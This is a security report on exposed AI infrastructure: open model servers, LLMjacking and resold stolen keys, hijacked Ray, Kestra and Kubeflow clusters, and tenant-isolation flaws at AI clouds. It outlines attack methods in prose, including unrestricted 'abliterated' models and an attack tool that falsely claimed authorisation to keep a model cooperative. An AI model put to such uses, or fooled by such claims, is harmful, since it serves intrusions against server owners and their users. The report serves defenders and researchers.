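| Create a model from an existing one | Altered instructions under a familiar name | 121 |
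| Upload a model from the server to another machine | Loss of a private model | 24 |
| Delete a model | Time to replace it, or permanent loss if there is no other copy | 6 |
| Copy a model | Little by itself | 0 |

Listing the models does little direct harm, but it lets strangers judge whether the server is worth coming back to. Answering prompts takes up the graphics processor, so the owner's prompts may have to wait. The wait is longer if a stranger asks for a model that isn't in memory, because the server has to load it first. Ollure imitates this loading time with a delay of 52 to 54 seconds. Most of the prompts it received were trivial, such as small sums or requests to repeat a word, and were probably sent to check whether a working model was there.

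Strangers can choose what the owner's machine runs by telling it to download a model. Of the download requests, 501 named "abliterated" models, modified so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Another ten gave an internal network address instead of a model's name, apparently to make the server fetch cloud credentials or contact other programs on its own network. Visitors also tried to exploit CVE-2024-39722, a flaw that let outsiders learn which files were on the server by putting file paths in model names.

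Creating a model can affect the owner's users directly. In 29 requests, visitors tried to give a new model the name of a well-known one, which could lead people to use the altered version by mistake. Another 27 requests added text about a supposed security flaw and asked for a Bitcoin donation. The few deletions look more like cleanup than sabotage, because they removed test models that visitors had apparently created themselves.

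### Paid models and tools

Ollama can also forward prompts to larger models that run in the cloud under the owner's account. The owner's hardware limits how much a stranger can use a local model, but a forwarded prompt may use up the owner's paid allowance or add to their bill. Visitors to Ollure seem to know this, as they requested a cloud model by name in about 17% of their prompts.

Tools can make a server more valuable to outsiders. Some visitors to Ollure, a decoy server, sent prompts with a list of tools, including ones for reading and writing files. On a real server, the prompts wouldn't have given them access to the owner's files, because Ollama doesn't carry out a model's tool requests itself. But the visitors could have used the model for free to run their own AI agent.

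Strangers who can reach an application that carries out the model's requests itself may be able to read the owner's files. In an example from SentinelLABS, a stranger asks which API keys appear in a company's code, and the application may answer if it can search the code and has no login. Strangers can also use a tool that fetches web pages to send traffic from the owner's address, which helps if it is a home address because many websites trust those more than the addresses of rented servers. SentinelLABS rates exposed tools as the most severe risk it found, but it did not test these attacks.

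### Reading other people's prompts

llama.cpp, another free program for running models, has a debugging function that shows the text of prompts sent to the server. Its documentation strongly advises against enabling it on servers in real use. UpGuard (2025) found about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers at any one time in March 2025, and 117 of them let anyone read prompts. The researchers used only functions that read information, to avoid disrupting the servers.

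Most of the 117 servers exposed little. Fifty showed the same stock test question, 44 had no prompt, and UpGuard found no corporate data on any of the 117. But three ran chatbots for long erotic roleplay, and two of these were in regular use. UpGuard checked those two once a minute for a day and collected 952 different messages, some of them from sexual stories about fictional children. The people who wrote the messages probably didn't know that strangers could read them.

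A memory flaw in older versions of Ollama could expose other people's prompts, even though Ollama has no function for showing them. The security company Cyera discovered the flaw and named it Bleeding Llama. A model file lists how much data each part contains, and Ollama didn't check those sizes against the actual data. If a stranger supplied a file that listed more data than it contained, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever else was in its memory and saved the result in a new model. The stranger could then send that model to their own machine with Ollama's normal upload function.

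According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. The flaw affects all versions before 0.17.1 and has a severity score of 9.1. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) adds that a server used by coding agents could leak the files and program output those agents send to the model.

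Cyera, which sells data-security software, overstates how many people were at risk. It says Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, which the CVE record contradicts. Its figure of about 300,000 exposed servers is also far above the other counts.

The fix became public on 25 February 2026, but the CVE record didn't appear until 4 May. For more than two months, scanners that relied on CVE numbers couldn't flag the flaw, while anyone who studied the public fix could have worked it out. CISA knew of no exploitation when the record came out. Operators who can't update can require a login for creating and uploading models, and block the server from sending data to unknown machines. Cyera also advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace the keys stored on it.

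### How stolen access became a trade

People who sell stolen model access find it, test that it works and then resell it. The security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in May 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* described intruders who broke into a server through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They copied the server's cloud credentials and tried to use them on ten cloud-hosted model services. Sysdig calculated that, in the worst case, such an attack could cost more than $46,000 a day.

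By September 2024, Sysdig had seen intruders try to switch on models that their victims had never enabled, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large AI bill. Sysdig also raised its estimate of a victim's costs to over $100,000 a day for the most advanced models. Some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people in sanctioned countries or people whom model providers had banned.

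In January 2026 the AI security company Pillar Security reported a campaign it called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which covered all three steps. The company's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, which shows how active the attackers were but not how many victims they had. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked groups behind the campaign, one of which searched for exposed AI services. According to a later Techzine article, the sellers charged 40 to 60% less than the normal price.

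The largest reported bills come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by its threat researchers and its incident-response company, Mandiant. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These figures are better evidence than Sysdig's early estimates because they come from real cases, but they are not typical, since companies usually call in incident responders only when something has gone badly wrong.

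The thieves in Google's cases most often got in with leaked or stolen cloud credentials. One group also set up a page that invited people to join a community of AI users. The page sent them to the real model provider's site and asked them to paste back some technical text, which contained a working login token. The thieves could then use their accounts without a password or a second login check.

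*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and sell access to them as one service. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million in costs for a single victim.

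*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of several investigations, describes an experiment in which Stony Brook University researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages. The OpenAI keys sat unused for weeks, and then someone spent the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think thieves had checked the keys and held them until a buyer used them. The pattern is consistent with a trade in stolen keys, but a thief who came back later would have produced it too.

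Amazon also used decoys, and saw criminals' AI agents grade stolen keys by whether they worked and what they gave access to. The agents rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low value. In the largest campaign, the thieves used stolen keys to run the agents that were looking for more keys.

### Working out a bill

The size of a bill depends on how fast the thieves use the model, what it costs and how long nobody notices:

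Bill = tokens per second × 3,600 × hours × price per token

Suppose the average price is $10 per million tokens across prompts and answers, and one conversation uses 100 tokens per second. Actual prices differ greatly between models, and providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

| Conversations at once | Tokens per second | One hour | One night (8 hours) | A weekend (60 hours) |
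|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $3.60 | $28.80 | $216 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $360 | $2,880 | $21,600 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $3,600 | $28,800 | $216,000 |

One person chatting on a stolen key would take a long time to run up a noticeable bill. At this price, reaching $100,000 in a day would take about 1,160 conversations running at once, all day. A reseller with many customers or a program that sends requests automatically can produce that much traffic.

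Under the same assumptions, a customer who kept one conversation running for an hour a day would use $108 worth of tokens in a 30-day month. The seller can offer this for a $60 subscription only because the victims of the theft pay for the tokens.

*$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026) is a Google developer forum post by a small Polish company that runs a taxi dispatch service. The company's account received 1,041,183 requests in 90 minutes on 10 July 2026, starting at 01:05 UTC. About a third failed, probably because they exceeded Google's rate limits. The charges came to about $9,300 an hour, so eight hours at that rate would have cost more than $74,000. The company says that Google's safety team had flagged the project, but that a billing review found no evidence of abuse. This is only the company's side of the dispute, but it suggests that victims can't count on a refund.

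Thieves also try to stay unnoticed for longer. Sugue describes one who repeatedly created accounts inside the victim's cloud project and soon deleted them, while watching the project's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

The costs are much smaller on an open server that runs only local models. A 400-watt graphics card running for 24 hours uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $3 at an assumed price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner of a home server may never notice this on an electricity bill, so strangers could keep using the server for months.

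### An open server behind an attack tool

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone use an open Ollama server to run a program designed to break into other computers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the program asked the model to identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws and write code to exploit them. If an attempt worked, the model could look for passwords in the files the program obtained and suggest how to gain wider access.

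The program sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read how it worked. It was designed to use several kinds of model, and some requests still named commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama doesn't offer. The operator had apparently switched from a paid service to somebody else's open server. The program could make hundreds of requests in a single attack, and requests there were free and unlimited.

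The operator was still developing the program, adding new stages and changing existing ones during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours. The program returned two days later with the additions. In one version, the model could only suggest attacks, and ordinary code checked whether they had worked, which would stop the model from reporting false successes.

Sysdig saw no attack on a real victim. Every target was on a private network, including practice applications the operator had set up and an address range used by a training service for security testers. Clark accepts that the program might have a legitimate purpose, but points out that using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The instructions described the tests as authorised, but Clark reads this as a way to keep the model cooperative, not as evidence of permission. Clark gives no success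 rate, so the case shows that people use open servers to develop attack tools, but not how well those tools work.

### What model providers can't see

Companies that sell access to models watch for misuse such as phishing and hacking, and can close the accounts used for it. This works best when the person using the model is the account holder, but a stranger using a stolen key or an open server is not.

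| How someone reaches a model | Who pays | What the model's provider can see | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own account | The user | The prompts and the user's account | The provider |
| A stolen key | The key's owner | The prompts, under the victim's name | The provider or the victim |
| A reseller that pools stolen keys | Several victims | Prompts from many customers, spread over several victims' accounts | The provider or each victim, one key at a time |
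| An open server with a local model | The server's owner | Nothing | The owner or their hosting company |

Monitoring still helps providers catch stolen keys. A taxi company that suddenly sends almost 200 requests per second is easy to spot, and cancelling the key stops anyone from using it. Identifying the person behind the requests is much harder. Someone banned for misuse can buy access from a reseller and return through a victim's account. The reseller can also move a customer to another key when one stops working.

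A provider can't see what people do with a local copy of its model, and at least one espionage group seems to have chosen local models for this reason. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, inside cloud systems it had already broken into. Google says the group used these models to avoid providers' monitoring.

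The models on open servers are usually much less capable than the best commercial ones. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, and that most of the models were compressed to save memory. Such models can still write phishing emails in bulk. There is little direct evidence of how often strangers use them for harm. Ollure, a decoy, received only 19 plainly harmful prompts, such as requests for drug recipes. However, people with serious plans may have tested it, found no real model and left.

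The server's owner could watch for misuse instead, but an owner who doesn't know the server is open probably isn't reading its logs. Clark notes that the owner in a case like the June one would see only a busy machine and an open port. Outsiders who notice the misuse may not be able to find the owner. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19% of the hosts it found, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's machine after a complaint, but often nobody has that power over a server in someone's home.

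## How do outsiders take over compute jobs?

An open job interface lets strangers run any program they like, not just use a model as they could on an open model server. The interface is built to run submitted code, so if it has no login, anyone who can reach it can run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network, which is called remote code execution. They don't need to find a flaw in the software, because the cluster runs their program the same way it runs the owner's.

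Filters do little to stop strangers from submitting jobs, because a stranger's request can look exactly like an engineer's. The cluster has to check who sent it. Attacks on ordinary websites are easier to filter because they often need a strange-looking request, such as a search that contains database commands.

### Two jobs on one Ray cluster

A Ray cluster has one head node, which coordinates any number of worker machines. According to Ray's documentation, job requests go to a job server on the head node over ordinary web connections. The head node usually also runs the autoscaler. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the autoscaler adds workers when jobs require more resources than the cluster has and removes idle ones.

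Suppose the shop trains its chatbot on a cluster of four workers with eight GPUs each. The cluster's job interface is open, and an engineer and an intruder each submit a job.

| Step | The engineer's job | The intruder's job |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Names the training program and the packages it needs | Names the intruder's program in the same way |
| Identity check | None | None |
| Start | The program asks for 16 GPUs | The program asks what machines the cluster has |
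| Placement | The scheduler picks workers with enough free GPUs | The program sends one task to each worker |
| Access | Reads the support conversations and saves a model | Can usually read the same files, and any secrets stored with them |
| After the sender disconnects | Keeps running | Keeps running |

To place a task, Ray's scheduler first rules out machines that lack the necessary hardware, then chooses among the rest, normally favouring those that aren't busy. A program can also name the exact machine it wants. Ray's *Scheduling* recommends this only when other methods don't work, but naming machines is useful to someone who wants to run a program on every one of them.

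Ray's scheduler uses the resources a task reserves only for planning. Ray's *Resources* explains that a task that reserves one processor core can use several, and Ray won't stop it. An intruder's program can therefore reserve very little and still slow down everything else on the machine.

Hiding the job page would leave other ways in. Ray warns that outsiders can also run code through a separate service for interactive work and through the Python objects that Ray's programs send each other. Ray packs these objects in a format related to pickle, the format behind the LMCache flaw.

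### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that intruders had been submitting their own jobs to open Ray clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, with thousands of servers in total. The owners included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs, so the researchers could read many of the intruders' commands.

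The campaign's start date is uncertain. On 21 February 2024, intruders installed the first miner that Oligo's researchers noticed. The researchers date the earliest evidence to 5 September 2023, because internet records showed a related address accepting connections since then. That suggests an earlier start but doesn't prove one, because a server can run for months before anyone uses it in an attack. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, also gives September 2023, but it cites Oligo, so it isn't independent confirmation.

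Most of the compromised clusters contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. A miner does calculations in exchange for digital coins. A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's machine opens to the intruder's, which lets the intruder run commands on the victim's machine. Some miners ran only in memory, leaving no program file for a scanner to find.

Miners usually work through a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and splits the reward. One miner's command included its account name, so the researchers could look up the account on the pool's public leaderboard, where it ranked 148th out of 3,216.

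The intruders also took password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords that a thief can try to crack later. The job history showed that the command for reading them had succeeded several times. The researchers found many other secrets on the machines:

- logins for production databases
- private keys for connecting to other machines
- tokens for OpenAI accounts
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which would let someone replace a company's published models
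- tokens for the payment service Stripe and the messaging service Slack

The intruders could have taken all of these, but Oligo doesn't show that they did.

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. It didn't publish the calculation but noted that one GPU machine on Amazon's cloud could cost up to $858,480 a year. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Many of the compromised machines were probably cheaper. The estimate is also much larger than what the intruders could have earned in a few months.

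### ShadowRay 2.0

By early November 2025, a different group using the name IronErn440 was attacking Ray clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz think this campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, may have begun in September 2024.

The intruders first sent a small test job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job told each machine to contact a public testing service, and contact showed that the machine had run the job. The intruders then sent larger programs to the clusters that had responded. When a program failed, Ray's job history showed the error message, so they could correct the program and submit it again.

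One of the intruders' programs spread through a cluster by using Ray's scheduler. It retrieved a list of working machines and submitted the intruders' commands to each one by name. On a cluster with 1,000 machines, one accepted job could start 1,000 copies. The intruders didn't need passwords for the other machines or a flaw in those machines' software. A firewall between the machines would have had to let the commands through because they were sent as normal Ray traffic.

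Another program counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60% of them for mining. It rounded down, so a cluster with 64 processor cores would lose 38. Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the limit was meant to avoid attention, since the owner's jobs could continue on the rest. The intruders didn't always keep to it, and several clusters showed 99% processor use. On one cluster with more than a thousand machines, about 60% of the machines ran at full capacity, so the limit may sometimes have applied to the share of machines rather than the load on each.

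Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the intruders hid GPU mining from Ray's dashboard. On one cluster, programs occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while the dashboard showed 0% GPU use. A hidden miner could produce these readings, but so could an idle model loaded in memory. The better evidence of GPU mining is that the intruders used scripts that checked for GPUs and later added a specialised GPU miner.

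Several groups of intruders competed for the same clusters. Their scripts stopped rival miners and blocked the mining pools those miners used. Some scripts also stopped any program, other than the intruders' own miner, that used more than 25% of a processor. A training run can easily exceed that limit, which may be why the attackers often ended the owners' work too.

Closing the job interface was not enough to remove the intruders. They had added their own login keys, given their programs names that looked like parts of the operating system, and set machines to fetch new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where developers share code. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and the group was using GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, the group opened another within two hours.

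### What the intruders took besides computing power

The clearest theft in ShadowRay 2.0 was of database credentials. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the intruders copied a MySQL login from the settings of Ray jobs, which gave full administrative control of a database behind a working application. The compromised machines also held cloud credentials and other tokens.

One server was connected to a shared folder with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, AI models and datasets from several years of a company's work. Wiz's summary of the campaign says the intruders copied source code, models and datasets, but the original report supports only the claim that they could access the files. The original report also says the archive would expand to petabytes. That would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, which is implausible for AI models.

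The group also used its victims' machines against other people. It used some clusters to search for more open Ray dashboards and send them test jobs, which could lead it to new victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw a command for a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overload a server until it stops responding. The owner of a hijacked cluster may therefore receive complaints about attacks that came from its address.

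### The Kestra login bypass

Kestra has a login, but a flaw let outsiders get past it. Kestra was meant to skip the login for one public settings address, but it recognised that address only by its ending, so it also skipped the login for other addresses with the same ending. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-49869 Detail* (2026), this let a stranger create and run workflows. Kestra's tools for running scripts are on by default, so the workflow's commands would run as root inside the worker's container. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the flaw.

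Microsoft (2026) has high confidence that intruders used this flaw in the Kestra case it investigated. Once past the login, they could run commands without another flaw, because workflows are designed to run commands. The monitoring data showed that the workflow system started two command sessions close together. The intruders did little more than open a command line in the first session and did most of their work in the second.

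That work included the search through other containers' settings, which was possible because Kestra had access to Docker's control channel. Microsoft says the settings contained cloud, database and API secrets, but doesn't say whether anyone later used them. The patch fixes the login but doesn't remove Kestra's access to Docker. An operator who only installs the patch would face the same problem if someone found another way to run a workflow.

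The intruders also downloaded a miner from its public release page, renamed it and left it running in the background. In a later session, they ran a script to collect more data and saved the results in Kestra's storage for workflow values. They never saved the script as a file, so someone who searched the machine only for unfamiliar files could have missed this step.

### Kubeflow in 2020 and 2021

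In 2020, cryptocurrency miners took over machine-learning clusters through exposed dashboards for Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes. Oligo later described ShadowRay as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure, and MITRE repeats this. The claim is correct only if an exposed Kubeflow dashboard counts as a misconfiguration and Ray's missing login counts as a vulnerability. Anyscale disputes that the missing login is a vulnerability.

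In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container image (a packaged program ready to run) on tens of customers' clusters. The image contained a cryptocurrency miner, and most of the affected clusters ran Kubeflow. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) concludes from this pattern that the intruders got in through Kubeflow's dashboard. By default, only people with access to the cluster could open the dashboard, and they had to set up a tunnel each time. Microsoft believes some users exposed the dashboard to the internet to avoid this step.

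A visitor to an exposed Kubeflow dashboard could start a notebook from any container image, including one with a miner inside. The visitor could also run code in a normal notebook to launch the miner, because the notebook's cluster account could start new containers by default. Microsoft's summary of the attack suggests that the second method was used.

In a second campaign, which appeared near the end of May 2021, the intruders used Kubeflow's pipelines, which run a series of containers as steps in a machine-learning task. Weizman (2021) reports in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* that the containers came from the official images of TensorFlow, a common machine-learning toolkit. The mining instructions were in the command that each container ran, so a security team that checked only where its images came from would have found nothing wrong.

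On each cluster, the intruders started at least one container to mine with the processor and another to mine with the GPU. They also ran one to check what hardware was available. The containers appeared on many clusters at the same time, which suggests the intruders had already searched for open dashboards and kept a list.

### What is known about notebooks

A notebook runs whatever code a visitor types, so it is also a way to submit jobs, although people usually think of it as a document. Jupyter's documentation gives this ability to run code as the reason its server requires a token by default. The token is probably one reason Hou and colleagues could not list files or running sessions on any of the exposed Jupyter servers they sampled.

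The 2020 Kubeflow attack shows that an intruder may be able to use a notebook to take over more of a cluster, depending on the permissions of the notebook's account. Intruders have also broken in through Marimo, a newer notebook program. These cases don't show how often intruders take over notebooks.

### What happens to the owner's jobs

Anyone who can run code on a training cluster can interfere with training in many ways, but researchers have seen only some of these in real attacks.

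| Effect on the owner | How it can happen | Evidence from the Ray, Kestra and Kubeflow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Slower training | Miners compete for processors and GPUs | Researchers saw heavy mining but didn't measure the slowdown |
| Waiting jobs | The intruder reserves hardware the owner needs | Likely, given how Ray's scheduler works |
| Failed jobs | The intruder stops programs that use a lot of power | Seen in ShadowRay 2.0 |
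| Altered code or data | The intruder's program can change the job's files | Possible, but no reported case |
| Copied model files | The intruder's program can read them | Models were within reach, but nobody showed that they were copied |
| Stolen secrets | Jobs keep secrets in files and settings | Seen in both ShadowRay campaigns and the Kestra case |
| Higher bills | Machines run longer, or the cluster adds more | Researchers estimated rental values, but no victim published a bill |

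Slow or delayed training is easy to mistake for an ordinary technical problem. Suppose the intruder reserves 19 of the 32 GPUs on the shop's cluster. Only 13 remain, so the engineer's job, which needs 16, can't fully start. If Ray's autoscaler is on and is allowed to add machines, it rents another worker and the training goes ahead. The engineer notices nothing unusual, but the shop pays for the extra worker.

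A miner that runs without reserving hardware slows down the owner's jobs. The autoscaler adds workers based on the resources jobs have requested, not on the machines' actual load, so it won't add one to make up for the miner.

Altered training data would be much harder to find than a cryptocurrency miner. A company might not notice until its model gave bad answers, and even then it might blame the original data rather than suspect that someone had tampered with it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

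### What a hijacked machine costs

The value of the stolen computing time depends on the rental price and on how much of the machine the intruder uses:

Cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × hours × share taken

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100, a GPU widely used for training, at $3 to $4 an hour in November 2025. A machine with eight of them provides 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days. If a miner uses 60% of those hours, the owner loses 3,456 GPU-hours.

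| Rental price | Whole machine for 30 days | 60% of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| $3 per GPU-hour | $17,280 | $10,368 |
| $4 per GPU-hour | $23,040 | $13,824 |
| $98 per hour for the machine | $70,560 | $42,336 |

The last row uses the highest Amazon price that Oligo gave in 2024, converted from a yearly cost. It shows how much the result depends on the type of machine. Rounding also changes the result, because 60% of eight GPUs is 4.8. A miner that used only whole GPUs and rounded down would take four, which would cost $8,640 to $11,520 at the A100 prices.

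These amounts won't necessarily appear on the owner's bill. If the machine would have been running anyway, the bill stays the same, but the owner gets less work for the money. If the mining job keeps the machine running when the owner would have switched it off at the end of a project, the owner pays for the whole machine, including the 40% that nobody uses.

The number of machines in a cluster can be a poor guide to its cost. The large cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 had more than a thousand machines and would rent for $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per machine. A single A100 at $3 an hour costs over $26,000 a year, so most of the machines were probably ordinary servers without expensive GPUs. Even so, 60% of the cluster for a month would be worth at least $150,000.

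An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on someone else's machine probably earns much less than the owner loses. If mining reliably brought in more than the rental price, people could rent GPUs and mine legally. The intruder can profit even when mining earns very little, because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity.

### Why miners turn up more often than thieves

Mining is hard to hide completely because a miner has to keep running to make money, and it usually stays in contact with a mining pool. The owner may notice the busy processors, and a monitoring program can recognise the connection to the pool. Password theft is harder to detect because a thief can copy a password in less than a second and never return. The records may show only that a job read a file, which is normal activity.

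Mining cryptocurrency is also an easy way to make money from a stolen machine, because it works on almost any computer and doesn't require a buyer. A stolen model may be worth more, but the thief has to work out what it does and find someone to buy it. Researchers quoted in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) say that mining can be lucrative after a break-in to a cloud system. In that case, intruders mined cryptocurrency after taking over gateways to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

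Researchers can also recognize a large mining campaign more easily than the theft of one company's model, because the same programs and pool accounts appear on many machines. Microsoft found the first Kubeflow campaign this way. In October 2026 researchers described PoeLLM, a network of more than 3,400 servers infected with mining software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the infected machines used a poem to work out which control servers to contact, and the operators changed four of its words 11 times to redirect them. Kenney (2026), in *A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers*, adds that the campaign targeted AI servers.

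The number of miners is therefore a poor guide to how common theft is, and the same intruders may both mine and steal. A group called TeamPCP attacked open Ray dashboards and several other kinds of exposed service in December 2025. Morag (2026), in *Threat Alert*, lists data theft, ransomware, extortion and mining among the group's aims. In the first ShadowRay campaign, the same job histories recorded both the miners and the commands that read the password hashes.

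## How well are customers separated on shared AI clouds?

Researchers who signed up as ordinary customers of shared AI clouds have repeatedly reached systems that handled other customers' data. They didn't need an open job interface, because these clouds run customers' code as a service.

GPUs are expensive, so providers keep them busy by running several customers' work on the same machines. Each customer is called a tenant, and tenant isolation means keeping each tenant away from the others' data and from the provider's own systems.

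### Why a model can be a program

A model is mostly numbers, but the file that stores them can also contain code. Many models made with PyTorch, a common machine-learning toolkit, are saved in pickle, the Python format behind the LMCache flaw. A provider that loads a customer's pickle file may therefore run code the customer put in it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and their descriptions.

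Hugging Face, which both shares and runs models, scanned pickle files and marked those it considered dangerous. In 2024, Wiz found that Hugging Face would still run the marked models, because many of its users relied on the pickle format.

Other services openly accept code from customers. Replicate, which hosts models, takes a whole container. SAP AI Core, from the business-software company SAP, takes a file that lists the programs to run. Banning pickle wouldn't help these providers, so they have to isolate whatever the customer sends.

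### The layers between two customers

| Layer | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives each program its own view of files and running programs | A flaw in the shared kernel or in the tools that set up containers |
| Virtual machine | Gives each customer a simulated computer with its own kernel | A flaw in the host's software |
| Network rules | Stop a customer's program from contacting internal systems | An exemption, or a connection shared with another program |
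| Separate credentials | Limit what a program can do once it reaches an internal system | A key that opens too much |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's memory and hardware. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat the separation between them. In July 2026 AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a version of Linux, released a fix for such a flaw, called GhostLock. The flaw let an ordinary user gain root access, even from inside a container.

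A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because the customer's program runs on the virtual machine's kernel rather than the host's. The host still needs software to run the virtual machine and carry its network traffic, and flaws in that software can let a customer break out of the virtual machine.

### Hugging Face's internal credentials

Wiz's researchers added their own code to a copy of GPT-2, a small, well-known model, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. When they sent it a prompt, the code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud.

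The container could contact Amazon's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets the credentials for its own role. The researchers used those credentials to pose as one of the cluster's machines. They could then list the other containers and read secrets. Wiz says it could have reached other customers' models this way, but its demonstration stopped at reading the secrets.

A second Hugging Face service, Spaces, hosts customers' AI applications. The researchers found that applications were well isolated while running but had more network access while being built. During the build, the researchers could reach an internal store of container images and replace other customers' images.

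Both were configuration errors. Wiz recommended addressing the first with a setting that stops the metadata service's replies from reaching containers, and the second by requiring a login even on internal image stores. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the problems and began using Wiz's products to look for others, so Wiz also had a commercial interest in the story.

### Replicate's shared queue

At Replicate, the container confined code fairly well. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the researchers could run code as root inside it, but couldn't easily reach the host and had no account on the cluster. The weakness was that their container shared its network connections with a neighbouring container, which was already logged in to a Redis database.

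Redis required a password for new connections, and the researchers didn't have one. But the existing connection was unencrypted, and their container had permission to read and forge network traffic. They inserted their own commands into the neighbour's session, and Redis accepted them as the neighbour's.

Replicate used this database as a queue for requests from many customers. Each entry included the prompt, some details about the customer and an address for progress notifications. The researchers sent a request from a second account of their own, found it in the queue and changed its notification address to that of a server they controlled. The server then received the prompt and the answer, and could also change the answer.

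The researchers altered only their own request, but other customers' requests in the queue had no extra protection. This is good evidence that one customer could have read and changed another's requests. The causes were configuration and design choices, not a defect in Redis. Wiz reported the problems in January 2024 and Replicate fixed them promptly, though Wiz doesn't describe the fixes.

### SAP AI Core's trusted network

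SAP AI Core lets businesses train models on their own data, so the researchers could run code there without breaking any rules. SAP stopped them from running as root, and a network proxy kept their program away from internal services. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how they got past the proxy and what they found behind it:

| Error | Kind of error | What it gave the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's program could run under the proxy's own user account, which was exempt from the network rules | Gap in SAP's restrictions | Access to the internal network |
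| A log server displayed its settings, including cloud keys | Exposed secret | Logs from SAP's services and customers' programs |
| Six shared file systems accepted anyone on the network | Missing login | Customers' code and training data |
| A server for installing software answered questions from anyone on the network | Missing login | Keys for reading and replacing SAP's internal software |
| The same server also accepted installation requests | Missing login | Full control of the cluster |

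None of these steps required a defect in the underlying software. The installation server, part of an old version of the tool Helm, had no login by default. Its makers left operators to add one, as Ray's makers did.

Control of the cluster also exposed the keys customers had given SAP for their accounts elsewhere. The researchers checked this with their own account and retrieved its Amazon, SAP database and Docker keys in plain text. A break-in at SAP could therefore have spread to systems that SAP didn't run.

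Wiz reported the problems on 25 January 2024. SAP made its first fix on 16 February and replaced the relevant secrets, but Wiz got around that fix 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz argues that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced the takeover to a minor incident.

By then Wiz had reviewed several leading AI services. It described its successes at three of them but didn't say how many others had withstood its tests, so these cases can't show what share of providers had such weaknesses.

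### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Many AI clouds use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host for some tasks, so a flaw in it can let customers at many providers break out of their containers.

The first serious flaw Wiz found in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, came from a check that happened too early. The toolkit makes certain files available at new locations inside each container. It checked that all the locations were inside the container before connecting the files one by one, but connecting one file could change where the next location led. A specially made container could use this to access the host's whole file system.

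Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* how they used the flaw on two live services. On Replicate, they found the password for the Redis queue among the host's files, which again exposed customers' prompts and answers. Replicate's earlier repair had blocked one way of reaching the queue, but customers still shared the queue.

The second service was Paperspace, owned by the cloud company DigitalOcean. Its host held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and those credentials could give access to models, source code and customers' secrets. NVIDIA fixed the toolkit in version 1.16.2. Even after the patch, how much an intruder would find on a host still depended on how each provider had arranged its credentials.

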